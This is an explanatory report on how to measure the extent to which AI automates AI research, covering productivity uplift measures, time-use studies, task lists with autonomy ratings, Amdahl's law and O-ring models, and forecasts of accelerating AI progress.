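# Measuring how far AI could automate AI research

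## What it means for AI to automate AI research

AI research automation is the use of AI to do parts of the work of developing AI: choosing ideas, designing, building and running experiments, and analyzing the results. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to anything from a researcher who uses AI to suggest hypotheses to a team of AI systems that handles every stage. The leading AI companies openly aim to automate every stage, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it was adding to its codebase in May 2026, though people still set the goals.

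Companies want to know how far AI has automated AI research because they have to judge whether human reviewers are keeping up with what AI produces, and because some, including Anthropic, treat a large acceleration of that research as a safety threshold. Governments need the same information to decide what companies must report, how much human involvement to require and where to set regulatory limits.

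### One project from idea to result

Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open AI models, has published an unusually frank account of this kind of work. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company built SmolLM3, a language model small enough for a phone, and covers the dead ends as well as the final recipe. The model has 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

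One idea from that project concerns the memory a language model uses to produce text. The model stores intermediate results for every token it has already read, so the store grows with the length of the text. For an 8-billion-parameter model and a text of 8,192 tokens, it can take up 4 gigabytes, which is a lot on a phone. A known remedy, grouped query attention, saves memory by letting several parts of the network share the same stored results, but it might also make the model worse.

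Researchers can't settle the matter by reasoning alone. Training on scientific papers, for example, can make small models worse, even though the papers look like ideal training text. So a researcher runs an ablation, a small experiment that changes one thing and holds everything else constant. The team's standard ablation used a 1-billion-parameter model and 45 billion tokens, and took about a day and a half on eight H100s, Nvidia's data-center chips. For a fair comparison, the two models should be about the same size. Sharing stored results removes parameters, so the researcher may have to adjust other dimensions to compensate.

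Someone then has to interpret the results. The obvious measure is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token, but training on Wikipedia gives a lower loss than training on web pages without necessarily giving a more capable model. The team therefore also scored each model on questions about science, common sense and general knowledge. A change that helps, or that saves memory without doing too much harm elsewhere, goes into the recipe, as grouped query attention did for SmolLM3, and the new recipe becomes the baseline for testing the next idea.

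The team ran more than 100 ablations. These and debugging took 161,280 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), compared with 276,480 for the main training run. In the team's experience, a change that hurts a small model will also hurt a large one, but a change that helps a small model may have no effect on a large one. The team also had to restart the main run after 1 trillion tokens because of an unexpected problem.

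Small gains add up over many rounds. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records set by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43. One of the ideas, the Muon optimizer (a rule for adjusting a model's parameters), was later used to train far larger models such as Kimi K2. Interviews with two prolific contributors for a later METR note (2026) imply that each further 1% of speed took about 16 hours of human labor. The public record lists only the ideas that worked, so it leaves out any effort spent on those that didn't.

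### Tasks, productivity and progress

An AI agent that could set up the attention experiment from a one-line request would have automated a task. How much more the SmolLM3 team would then get done depends on how many hours the set-up used to take and how the team uses the time it saves. Whether the models would improve any faster also depends on the chips, because an ablation that needs a day and a half of computing would still take that long.

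People often confuse three questions: which tasks AI can do, how much more productive it makes researchers, and how much faster AI improves as a result. For Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic's staff were using in the spring of 2026, the answers differed widely. On a standing test of speeding up the code that trains a small AI model, it reached about 52 times the starting speed; a skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported about 4 times the output they would have had without AI. Yet AI's effect on Anthropic's overall pace of progress was "well short of" a sustained doubling, according to a company document quoted by Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR. These figures don't contradict each other. The 52 depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and Anthropic thinks the true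 gain in output was somewhat below 4 times.

### Four measures of labor uplift

"Four times as productive" can mean several things. Ryan Greenblatt distinguished four of them in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published in April 2026 by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

Serial labor uplift is the factor by which all staff would have to work faster, without AI, to be as productive as they are with it. The extra speed applies to everything they do, including meetings and thinking. Parallel labor uplift is the factor by which the number of staff would have to grow to reach the same productivity without AI, assuming the added staff have about the same skills and knowledge of the company as the present staff. Current-work speed-up is how much longer the work people now do with AI would take them without it. The fraction of work done by AI can be measured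 in lines of code, for example. It is the hardest of the four to interpret because people spend time gathering the context they need to instruct the AI, and it is unclear how to count that time.

Adding researchers helps less than making them faster. Ten researchers can run ten ablations at once, but an experiment that builds on an earlier result has to wait for it, and a larger staff needs more coordination. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, therefore compare imaginary companies by the size of their workforce, the time available for sequential work, and their computing power.

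A hypothetical team shows how much the four measures can differ. Ten researchers each work 40 hours a week, 20 on code and 20 on everything else: choosing ideas, reading results and talking. An AI system makes them nine times as fast at code and no faster at the rest. They keep the same hours, and the AI writes 95% of the lines of code. The example assumes that the value of their research is the square root of the product of code and everything else. It also assumes that value grows with the square root of headcount, so four times as many people produce twice as much.

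| Measure | Calculation | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Current-work speed-up | One person's weekly code would take 180 hours by hand; with the other 20 hours, that makes 200 instead of 40 | 5 |
| Serial labor uplift | Nine times the code, the same amount of everything else: √(9 × 1) | 3 |
| Parallel labor uplift | Three times the value takes nine times the people | 9 |
| Fraction of work done by AI | Share of lines of code | 95% |

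A company could truthfully report any of these. Someone who concluded from "95%" that the team now works twenty times as fast would overestimate its serial uplift almost sevenfold.

The current-work figure is higher than the serial one because the team now writes a great deal of code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. If the researchers had kept to their old workload, each would finish it in about 22 hours instead of 40, a speedup of only 1.8 times. METR (2026) derived a general result that the gain in value lies between the gain on old tasks and the gain on new ones, provided that people divide their time to get the most value and judge AI's help correctly. The range widens as AI's help becomes more uneven across tasks. For an engineer who splits the day evenly between documents and code changes, the gains are 33% on old tasks and 50% on new ones if AI doubles coding speed,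 but 67% and 200% if it makes coding five times as fast. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that adds little value and that people take on only because AI has made it quick.

Real estimates show the same spread. From records of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, METR (2026) estimated that seven of its own technical staff saved time by a factor of about 1.5 to 13. This estimate is for current work and covers only the tasks on which they used the agent. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in the value of their work, depending on the question. The question about how long the same value would have taken without AI is close to the serial notion, and the question about how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team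 would need is close to the parallel notion. METR had expected larger numbers for the copies question, but the answers did not clearly show this. Respondents may not distinguish the two notions even when the questions are worded to separate them.

### Substitutes and complements

The serial uplift of 3 for the invented team depends on the square-root rule, which is an assumption about how well code can substitute for everything else. Two things are complements when one is of little use without the other, like left and right shoes, and substitutes when one can replace the other, like butter and margarine (both examples are Kwa's).

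The same two tasks and the same ninefold coding speedup give a different uplift if code and the other work are strict complements, meaning that each unit of code needs a matching unit of the other work. The researchers then do best to cut coding to 4 hours and spend 36 on the other work, which produces 1.8 times as much as before. Even infinitely fast coding could only double their output, because the time they spend on the other work could only rise from 20 hours to 40. If the two are perfect substitutes, the researchers do best to spend all 40 hours coding, and they produce nine times as much. The same effect on coding can therefore give an uplift of 1.8, 3 or 9, depending on how well one kind of work can substitute for the other.

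Economists place a case on this scale using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. It is zero for the shoes, 1 for the square-root rule and infinite for perfect substitutes. Kwa treats its value for AI research as unknown, but argues that it cannot be near zero at Anthropic, where staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. If coding had taken half their time and been a strict complement to their other work, their code output could at most have doubled. Human review still became a new bottleneck as Anthropic's staff produced more code.

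### From hours to a feedback loop

An estimate of how much AI speeds up its own development usually starts with what researchers spend their time on and which of those tasks AI can do or speed up. Together with an assumption about substitution, these give a labor uplift. The next step is to use the labor uplift to estimate the research speed-up, which is the factor by which algorithms and methods improve faster because of AI. The research speed-up is then used to estimate the overall progress speed-up, which also counts progress from more training compute. Faster progress brings better AI sooner, and better AI may raise the labor uplift again, in a loop called recursive self-improvement.

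Speeding up research staff tends to speed up overall AI progress by a smaller factor. Researchers also need experiment compute, the computing power used to test ideas, so staff who work three times as fast with the same chips do not triple the pace of research. In the note for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guesses that the pace is proportional to labor speed to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. With compute fixed, the invented team's threefold labor speedup makes research 3^0.55, or about 1.83, times as fast. Greenblatt also attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which the team's speed does not affect, so overall progress is (2/3 × 1.83) + 1/3, or about 1.55, times as fast. These constants are uncertain. Greenblatt also finds labor exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would change the final figure to 1.26 or 1.77.

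Errors in estimating the serial labor uplift carry through to the estimate of overall progress. In April 2026, Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that the uplift at Anthropic was about 1.55. In July, Kwa estimated about 2.5 from the growth in code. With Greenblatt's central constants, overall progress would be 18% faster at the lower figure and 44% faster at the higher one.

Another approach is to check whether AI capabilities, the output of AI research, are rising faster. METR regards this as a lagging measure because the evidence appears only once a finished model has the capabilities. Analysts also have to separate AI's contribution from those of human researchers and larger training runs.

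The feedback loop is the least certain step. It will speed up only if AI's ability to find improvements grows faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find. Compute shortages and the difficulty of fitting AI into an organization's work could slow it, though Chan and colleagues think at least some acceleration is plausible.

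## How AI researchers spend their time

A time share is the fraction of researchers' working hours that goes to one kind of task, such as coding or reading results. Faster coding matters more at a company where researchers code for 25 hours of a 40-hour week than at one where they code for 5. Good figures for AI researchers are scarce, and most are self-reported.

### Ways to record working time

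The cheapest method is to ask people how they remember spending their time. For *Time Warp* (2025), software developers at Microsoft estimated how many hours they had spent in the previous workweek on activities such as coding new features, debugging, code review and meetings. They also gave the percentage of time each activity would take in an ideal week. The previous week is easier to recall than a typical week, but it may have been unusual. Developers may also remember the two days they lost to one bug and forget forty short conversations.

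People can misjudge how long work took even when they have just finished it. In METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 developers worked on real issues in their own projects, with AI allowed on a randomly chosen subset. Afterward they believed that AI had cut their working time by about 20%, but the tasks with AI had taken 19% longer. The tools of early 2025 are out of date, but the misjudgment came from the developers rather than the tools.

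A diary shortens the period that people have to remember. In the American Time Use Survey, interviewers take each respondent through the previous day in order, so the hours have to add up to 24. People who keep their own work diaries tire of them and fill in several hours at once, so they end up relying on memory again. Diaries also tend to have room for only one activity at a time, so a researcher who reads a paper while a model trains has to pick one. The results also depend on what counts as work. METR's developers tracked their own hours and counted only active time, so two and a half hours of work spread over a week counted as two and a half hours. That rule would exclude the day and a half that a SmolLM3 ablation took to run, although the next decision had to wait for it.

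Experience sampling avoids most errors of memory by using a phone app to ask people at random moments what they are doing. The share of answers that name an activity is an estimate of the share of time spent on it. Estimates for one person are noisy. Eight prompts a day for a five-day week give 40 answers, so an activity that takes half the person's time could be estimated at anywhere from about 35% to 65%. An activity that takes 2% of the time, such as choosing what to work on next, would be missing from the answers in about 45% of such weeks. People may also ignore prompts when they are in a meeting or concentrating hard, in which case the method underestimates the time spent on both.

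Software can record which programs and files researchers have open, minute by minute, without interrupting them, but it doesn't record what they are using them for. A researcher with a graph of training loss on the screen may be analyzing a result or checking that a run hasn't crashed. When nothing on the screen changes, the researcher may be thinking or may be away at lunch.

### Epoch AI's interviews in 2024

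*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), written for Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, draws on interviews with eight researchers and engineers about their work. Four of the eight had helped develop large language models at leading companies or in leading open-source projects. Two were graduate students. Each interview lasted an hour, including 10 to 20 minutes on the participant's typical day and main tasks. The interviews predate today's coding agents.

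They described a loop of hypotheses, experiments and results, plus communication and the study of other people's work. This loop contains smaller ones. A researcher coding an experiment may get an unexpected result, form a hypothesis about its cause and run another experiment to test it. That time is hard to classify as coding, debugging or analysis, and Owen could not specify how long hypothesis creation takes because it overlaps with so many other activities.

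Participants' descriptions suggested that forming hypotheses takes little dedicated time, while engineering and debugging take a lot. Testing an idea means changing a large body of code and getting it to run, even if the idea fits in a sentence. One participant started with a very simple version and gradually added complexity, expecting about five rounds of debugging for a fairly complex method. Another described tracking down failures by checking whether the model trains on a single machine, comparing it with a case known to work, then scaling up or adding one new element at a time. Some errors are hard even to reproduce because they appear only occasionally.

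The hours also varied by role. People who ran small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate task. Those who worked on large training runs described considerable work in managing them. One kept a big spreadsheet of planned jobs, and another had to make sure that faults in the computing cluster did not stop experiments. Owen's two accounts differ slightly on seniority, and nobody had logged hours that could settle the difference. In the full report, senior participants spend less time on engineering as they move into management, but in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, a shorter summary of the same study, Owen (2024) calls engineering a core part of everyone's work.

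Owen then presented two engineering tests for AI agents and asked how much time the participants would save if AI could do such work. In one test, the agent has to add sparse attention to an existing model, then train the model further and measure its performance. Sparse attention lets a model compare each word with only some of the others. In the other test, the agent has to fix a bug that arises when operations on an Nvidia chip run at the same time. Six of the eight participants predicted that AI capable of one or both kinds of work would have a substantial effect, such as automating half or more of their current hours.

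The figure of half is based on a few remarks. One participant thought that an agent able to run well-defined experiments would automate 60% of their time, but they had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention, so that kind of task matched their work unusually well. Another said debugging took about 70% of coding time, which would be 35% of all working hours for someone who codes half the week. A skeptic thought an agent that could run such experiments would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". Owen calls these estimates approximate and speculative and suggests measuring time directly, for example by recording screens.

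The participants disagreed more about the following five years, to 2029. Two expected agents to write code and run experiments from plain-language instructions. Four expected better assistants but little full automation. The other two expected help with easier software work and little else, and one of them considered a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an optimistic upper bound for assistants. All eight thought automation would center on coding and debugging rather than forming hypotheses or interpreting results. They disagreed about when AI would be good enough and whether partial help would matter in the meantime.

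Progress in coding has moved closer to what the two optimists expected. By May 2026, Claude was writing most of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. In November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks on their own.

### Logging researchers' time with software

In March 2026 Chan and colleagues proposed a metric that would replace such recollections with automatic records, nicknamed "AI-powered Toggl" after a commercial time tracker. An AI system would classify the activity on each researcher's screen. The company would then report the mean and median share of time spent on each category and track them over the years.

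Eight of the suggested categories cover research itself: writing and debugging code, designing experiments, running and monitoring them, analyzing results, reading papers, designing systems, meetings, and setting up tools. Three more cover work with AI: instructing coding assistants, reviewing what they produce, and debugging their behavior. Chan and colleagues would consider a shift of hours from the research categories to the AI categories strong evidence of automation. The same log would also record how much time people spend checking AI's work.

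The metric has several weaknesses, most of them acknowledged in the proposal. Time spent on code does not measure the code's quality. Averages combine people of different skill who work on different problems. An hour of reviewing AI output may be more tiring than an hour of writing, and a researcher who solves a problem on a walk leaves no record. Time shares can also shift because the company has changed its priorities. Even a clear fall in reviewing time could mean that AI is making fewer mistakes or that people have stopped looking for them. Employees may object to the monitoring, and a detailed breakdown could reveal a company's strategy. Chan and colleagues proposed the metric before the software for it had been written.

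Nobody outside the AI companies appears to have published a diary study or activity log of AI researchers' hours from 2025 or 2026. The November installment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) treats how researchers allocate their time as one of the inputs to research, alongside their use of AI agents. The September installment describes researchers who use agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once. This is a problem for any log that assigns each minute to one activity.

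*Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) describes a pilot study in which AI agents wrote and evaluated multiple-choice questions. Although the agents wrote all the content, the project took about 80 hours of researcher time over ten days. Researchers spent 42 of those hours (52.5%) building and running the software pipeline, 10 collecting and formatting data, and 8 defining the research question. These figures are approximate and come from a single project that did not involve developing a new AI model.

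Logs of AI agents are easier to obtain than logs of people. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) breaks down how agents spent their time while trying to improve AI systems on several benchmarks. In six runs on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, agents spent 76% to 91% of the elapsed time waiting and submitting work for grading. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, the range was 35% to 95%. Even these records are incomplete. In one run by GPT-6-Astra, 36% of the time fell outside every recorded activity.

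### The ceiling that a time share sets

If the mix of work stays the same, the share of time researchers spend on a task limits how much AI can help by speeding up that task. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 50 of them for coding, and AI makes coding ten times as fast. Coding then takes 5 hours and the rest still takes 50, so the project takes 55 hours. The researcher can complete 100/55, or about 1.82, times as many projects as before. If coding took no time, the project would still take 50 hours, so output would only double.

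Gene Amdahl, a computer engineer, made the same argument in 1967 about computers with many processors, and it is now known as Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of the time becomes s times as fast, total output rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

| Share of hours that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | No time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
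| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |

Making 90% of the work twice as fast saves as much time as making half of it ten times as fast. The share of work that is sped up matters so much because the rest soon takes up most of the remaining time.

The formula can also be used to compare the answers in Owen's interviews. An agent that eliminated 60% of someone's hours would make that person at most 2.5 times as productive. If the skeptic's "hours or days" meant saving three days on a project of 60 working days, the productivity gain would be about 5%. The participant who considered a gain of 20% to 50% an optimistic bound was in effect assuming that AI would save between a sixth and a third of all hours.

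These ceilings hold only if researchers keep the same mix of work, including in the time they save, rather than shifting hours toward tasks AI has sped up. For the hypothetical team of ten, Amdahl's law gives a factor of 1.8 if the workload is unchanged, while the square-root rule gives 3 if the team writes more code.

Staff change their mix of tasks when they use AI. In a 2025 survey by Anthropic, engineers and researchers reported spending slightly less time on each category of task and producing considerably more. They also estimated that 27% of their work with Claude was tasks they would not otherwise have done. A calculation that assumes an unchanged workload leaves out any value those additional tasks have.

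Four of Owen's participants worried about reliability, since researchers have to check an unreliable AI system's work. If AI takes over all the coding in the 100-hour project but checking it takes 10 hours, the project needs 60 hours and the gain falls from 2 to 1.67. AI is also unlikely to speed up every part of a broad category equally, which lowers the gain further. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents passed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. A time study could count both as engineering, which is one reason to prefer finer lists such as the sixty-odd tasks in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026).

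Machine time can also limit how much AI speeds up research. If waiting and grading take 76% to 91% of the elapsed time, as in the AIME runs, an agent that did everything else instantly would finish only 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast, unless it needed fewer experiments or ran more of them at once. For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), the research group Forethought asked five researchers from leading AI companies to imagine replacing each employee with 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast as a human. The main conclusion was that computing power for experiments would probably become a bottleneck. A table of human working hours would not show this bottleneck, because people can do other things while a model trains.

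### Hours and importance

The share of time spent on each task changes once people use AI. In the 100-hour project, when coding becomes ten times as fast, it falls from 50% of the hours to 9%, and output rises by 82%. An analyst who has only the 9% figure can calculate that faster coding could raise output by at most another 10%, but could mistake that for the total possible gain from automating code. To calculate the gain so far, the analyst needs the time shares from before AI, which few companies recorded and which staff may now struggle to reconstruct.

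New tasks also take up some of the hours that AI saves. In METR's 2025 developer trial, screen recordings showed that when developers could use AI, they spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. Other activities shrink even though no one set out to automate them. At OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, the internal channels where researchers used to ask colleagues for help have gone quiet, and one team stopped holding office hours. By mid-August 2026, the company's agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human effort. With agents doing that much of the work, a record of how people spend their day covers a shrinking part of the research.

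Tasks that take little of a researcher's time can still have a large effect on the outcome. Six of Owen's participants stressed the importance of planning and choosing hypotheses, although these seemed to take little time. One said that early decisions matter so much because a poorly chosen topic affects everything that follows. Suppose a researcher takes two days to choose a topic and then works on it for 120. If AI made the choice instantly, it would save less than 2% of the total time. If AI helped the researcher find a topic twice as valuable, the same 122 days would produce twice as much value. Amdahl's law covers only the first effect, because it measures how fast work gets done and not how valuable the work is. So far, the large savings have been in tasks other than planning. The Next Web notes that high-level planning is still a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents produce.

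Researchers also sometimes think while doing other work. The most skeptical of Owen's participants argued that in new research, writing the code yourself helps you notice the decisions you have to make, and that you need to remember those decisions when something later goes wrong. Another participant thought researchers might need to know the details of an implementation. If they are right, some of the hours counted as coding are also spent thinking, and a researcher who handed the code to an agent would have to spend part of the saved time learning what it had done.

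## Breaking AI research into a list of tasks

An analyst can list the tasks that make up AI research, judge how much of each one AI can do, and add up the results. This gives more detail than a time study. Economists have studied automation this way for more than twenty years.

### How economists use task lists

Machines usually take over some of the tasks in a job rather than the whole job. The standard list of tasks for the United States is O\*NET, a government database of the tasks and skills required in about 1,000 occupations. To estimate how AI might affect an occupation, economists rate each of its tasks and calculate the share that AI could do. They can then combine these shares, weighted by the number of workers in each occupation, into an estimate for the whole economy.

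Early research on AI mostly rated exposure, which *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) defines as the technical possibility of automating a task. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, for example, counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for it without lowering the quality. A company may still leave an exposed task to people because AI costs too much or makes too many mistakes, so researchers have also begun to measure actual use, for instance by matching conversations with Claude to O\*NET tasks.

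O\*NET is of little help in breaking AI research into tasks. Its closest occupation is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks. The first is to analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software. As Epoch AI points out, that could describe almost everything an AI engineer does. For the SmolLM3 team, it would cover choosing the attention experiment, changing the code and finding out why the main training run had gone wrong. An AI system that could only change the code would have automated an unknown part of this one task.

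### Epoch AI's list

In June 2026, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho proposed a more detailed list in Epoch AI's newsletter, which presents its authors' views rather than the institute's. They compiled more than sixty tasks from earlier literature and their own brainstorming, and sorted them into six categories, which the technology research company Envisioning lists as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate.

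The attention experiment would involve all six. Someone decides that phone memory is worth working on, designs a comparison between similarly sized models, and builds the modified model. The team then runs the training, analyzes the loss and test scores, and communicates the result to colleagues.

Each category has subcategories with their own inputs and outputs. The "Run" category has three: monitoring training and test runs, keeping large computing clusters working, and keeping finished models available to users. Monitoring includes noticing a problem during a run and recovering from it, as the SmolLM3 team had to do after training on 1 trillion tokens.

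The list splits a task if AI would plausibly automate different parts of it at very different times. It divides tasks that call for research "taste" especially finely because people disagree about how soon AI will have it. One such task is deciding whether to scale up a particular recipe for post-training, the further training a model gets after its main run. Another option considered was to organize the list by stage of model development, but tasks such as writing experiment code would then have appeared several times.

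They rated how far they thought current AI automated each task, on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Rating | Name | AI's part in the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | None |
| 1 | Marginal | Occasional help, such as looking something up or polishing text |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person does most of it and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | Does large parts under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and combines the pieces |
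| 4 | Leads | Completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | Completes the task with little or no human involvement |

An agent would rate a 3 if it wrote the modified attention code but left the researcher to assemble the experiment. It would rate a 4 if it set up and ran the whole comparison from a one-line request, then submitted the result for approval.

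The paper describes these ratings as quite subjective and suggests that companies could replace them with internal tests. It also expresses the hope that an improved version could become a measure to track and extrapolate over time, such as the share of tasks that AI has automated.

That share would depend on how finely they had divided the list. If AI can do eight of ten tasks, the share is 80%. If someone splits each of the other two into four, AI can do eight of sixteen, or 50%, even though neither the AI nor the work has changed. Epoch AI lists tasks that need taste in extra detail, which would lower a share calculated by simple counting if AI learns those tasks last.

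Averaging the ratings causes a different problem, because the steps between levels are not equal. Two tasks rated 3 have the same average as one rated 5 and one rated 1. In the first case people still direct both tasks, while in the second they have handed one task entirely to AI.

### Anthropic's internal ratings

Anthropic applied a similar scale to its own work. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which it published in September 2026, introduced three measurements, including one of the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs. Park (2026) gives the results for August in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary of the release. Claude led 26% of the work, more than 90% was at "collaborates" or above, and none was at "autonomous". These names match levels 3 to 5 of Epoch AI's scale.

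The judge in this system is an AI model. According to Park, outsiders could verify the figures only if companies shared a common method and if a third party, or another company's model, checked the judge. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures by giving them about as much access to its data as its own risk assessors have.

The results depend heavily on the judge because at least 64% of the work was rated "collaborates", one level below "leads". If a slightly more lenient judge rated a tenth of that work one level higher, the share that Claude leads would rise from 26% to about 32% without any change in how people work. Replacing the judge with a newer model between two measurements could therefore produce a false trend.

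In November, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data. He concluded that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, and that research would plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his post, which contains only this conclusion and a chart, with no explanation of how he fitted the curve.

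A rough calculation gives the growth rate such a forecast requires. Shares can't exceed 100%, so forecasters often extend them along an S-shaped curve, on which the odds (the share AI leads divided by the share it doesn't) grow at a constant rate. In August 2026 the odds were 26 to 74, or about 0.35. If "leading research" means leading half of the work, the odds have to reach 1 by about June 2027, which means doubling every 6.6 months. If it means leading 90% of the work, they have to reach 9 by then, which means doubling about every two months.

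By the end of 2027, Claude would lead about 65% of the work on the slower curve, which is far from full automation, and about 98% on the faster one. Todd's two dates are therefore much more consistent with each other on the faster curve.

Even if the share reached 98%, people would still supervise and approve that work. Full automation would mean level 5, where the August figure was zero, so forecasters have no growth rate to extend. The forecast depends on the assumptions that work will move from "leads" to "autonomous" about as fast as it reached "leads", and that the tasks AI doesn't yet lead are not much harder to automate than those it does. Anthropic expects its figures to change if AI companies agree to slow down.

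### From a share of tasks to a gain in output

Suppose a research project has ten tasks and takes 100 hours. Eight of the tasks, such as writing code, starting runs and plotting results, take 5 hours each. The other two, designing the experiment and interpreting the results, take 30 hours each. AI then takes over the first eight and does them instantly and as well as the researchers did.

AI has now automated 80% of the tasks but only 40% of the hours. The project still takes 60 hours, so by Amdahl's law researchers can complete at most 100/60, or 1.67, times as many projects. If the two remaining tasks had taken 5 hours each and the other eight had taken 90 hours in total, automating the same 80% of the tasks would have made researchers ten times as productive.

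A task list therefore needs time shares before anyone can use it to estimate productivity, and so does Anthropic's 26% figure. If the 26% of tasks that Claude leads used to take 10% of staff hours, handing them to Claude can have saved at most 10% of staff time. The saving would be smaller because people still supervise work at that level.

### When one task decides the value of the rest

An eleventh task, choosing which idea to test, would add little to the project's total time. But if the idea is bad, the other ten tasks produce nothing useful, however well people or AI do them.

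The economist Michael Kremer modeled this kind of production in 1993. He named his model after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the model, the qualities of all the steps multiply together, so one failed step ruins the product. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor, who concludes from this that when machines make some steps cheaper, faster or more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable because more depends on them.

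If half of the ideas researchers choose are worth testing, 100 hours of work without AI produce half a useful result on average. The gain from AI depends on who chooses the ideas and what people do with the time they save.

| Arrangement | Projects per 100 hours | Good ideas | Useful results | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 1 |
| AI does the eight tasks | 1.67 | 50% | 0.83 | 1.67 |
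| AI also chooses the idea, but less well | 1.67 | 30% | 0.50 | 1 |
| AI does the eight tasks; people spend the 40 saved hours choosing better ideas | 1 | 90% | 0.90 | 1.8 |

Letting AI choose the idea raises the share of automated tasks from eight in eleven to nine in eleven but eliminates the entire gain. The gain in the last row is higher than the 1.67 that the hours alone would allow, because the researchers used the saved time to do better work rather than more of it.

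Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb developed this second effect in a 2026 model of O-ring production. As *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes it, people move the time they save to the tasks they still do, so tasks are automated in batches. Workers do a task better when they have more time for it, so a machine has to be better still to be worth using. Whether to automate one task therefore depends on which others the company has already automated.

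Small errors in routine tasks multiply too. If AI does each of the eight tasks correctly 95% of the time and nobody checks, all eight will be right in only 66% of projects. The gain then falls from 1.67 to 1.11. At 90% per task, the researchers would produce less useful output than they did without AI.

The O-ring model fits a single experiment better than a whole research program. A bug in the scoring code can make an ablation worthless, but the SmolLM3 team ran more than 100 ablations, and one failure wasted only the time and computing spent on it. The risk grows again when a team combines many accepted changes in one large training run, where a single bad change can harm the final model.

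### The order of the tasks

O\*NET lists tasks but not the order in which people do them. Demirer and colleagues argue that the order affects how much AI helps, because a person can let AI do several consecutive steps and check only the last. In their example, a data scientist has to define a question, find the data, analyze them, write a report and present it. If AI does the three middle steps in a row, the scientist can check only the report. If a person has to do the analysis, someone also has to check the data first.

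Suppose four steps each take 2 hours by hand. AI does them almost instantly, but each check takes an hour, and the AI tries again if a check fails. The four steps may be scattered among human tasks, so that each needs its own check, or they may follow one another and need only one check at the end.

| AI's success rate per step | Hours if scattered | Hours if consecutive |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.0 | 16.0 |
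| 70% | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| 90% | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| 99% | 4.0 | 1.0 |

The steps take 8 hours by hand. AI that succeeds half the time saves nothing, while AI that succeeds 90% of the time saves either 3.6 or 6.5 hours, depending on the order of the steps. A list would show four automatable tasks in both cases.

A company may give AI a step that a person would do more cheaply, because switching to a person would interrupt a chain of AI steps and require another check. Once AI becomes reliable enough for a longer chain, the company may hand over several steps together. Steady improvement in AI can therefore have little effect for a while and then a large one, which makes it hard to extrapolate the share of automated tasks.

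To test these ideas, Demirer and colleagues combined O\*NET's tasks with ratings of exposure and records of how people use Claude. They had a language model put each occupation's tasks in order, and also used business processes whose order practitioners had documented. In both sets, AI did consecutive steps far more often than expected by chance. AI was also more likely to do similar steps in workflows where it did the neighboring ones. It did fewer steps when the exposed ones were more scattered, even if the same share was exposed. The evidence concerns ordinary occupations and business processes, but it shows that the share of exposed tasks can be misleading.

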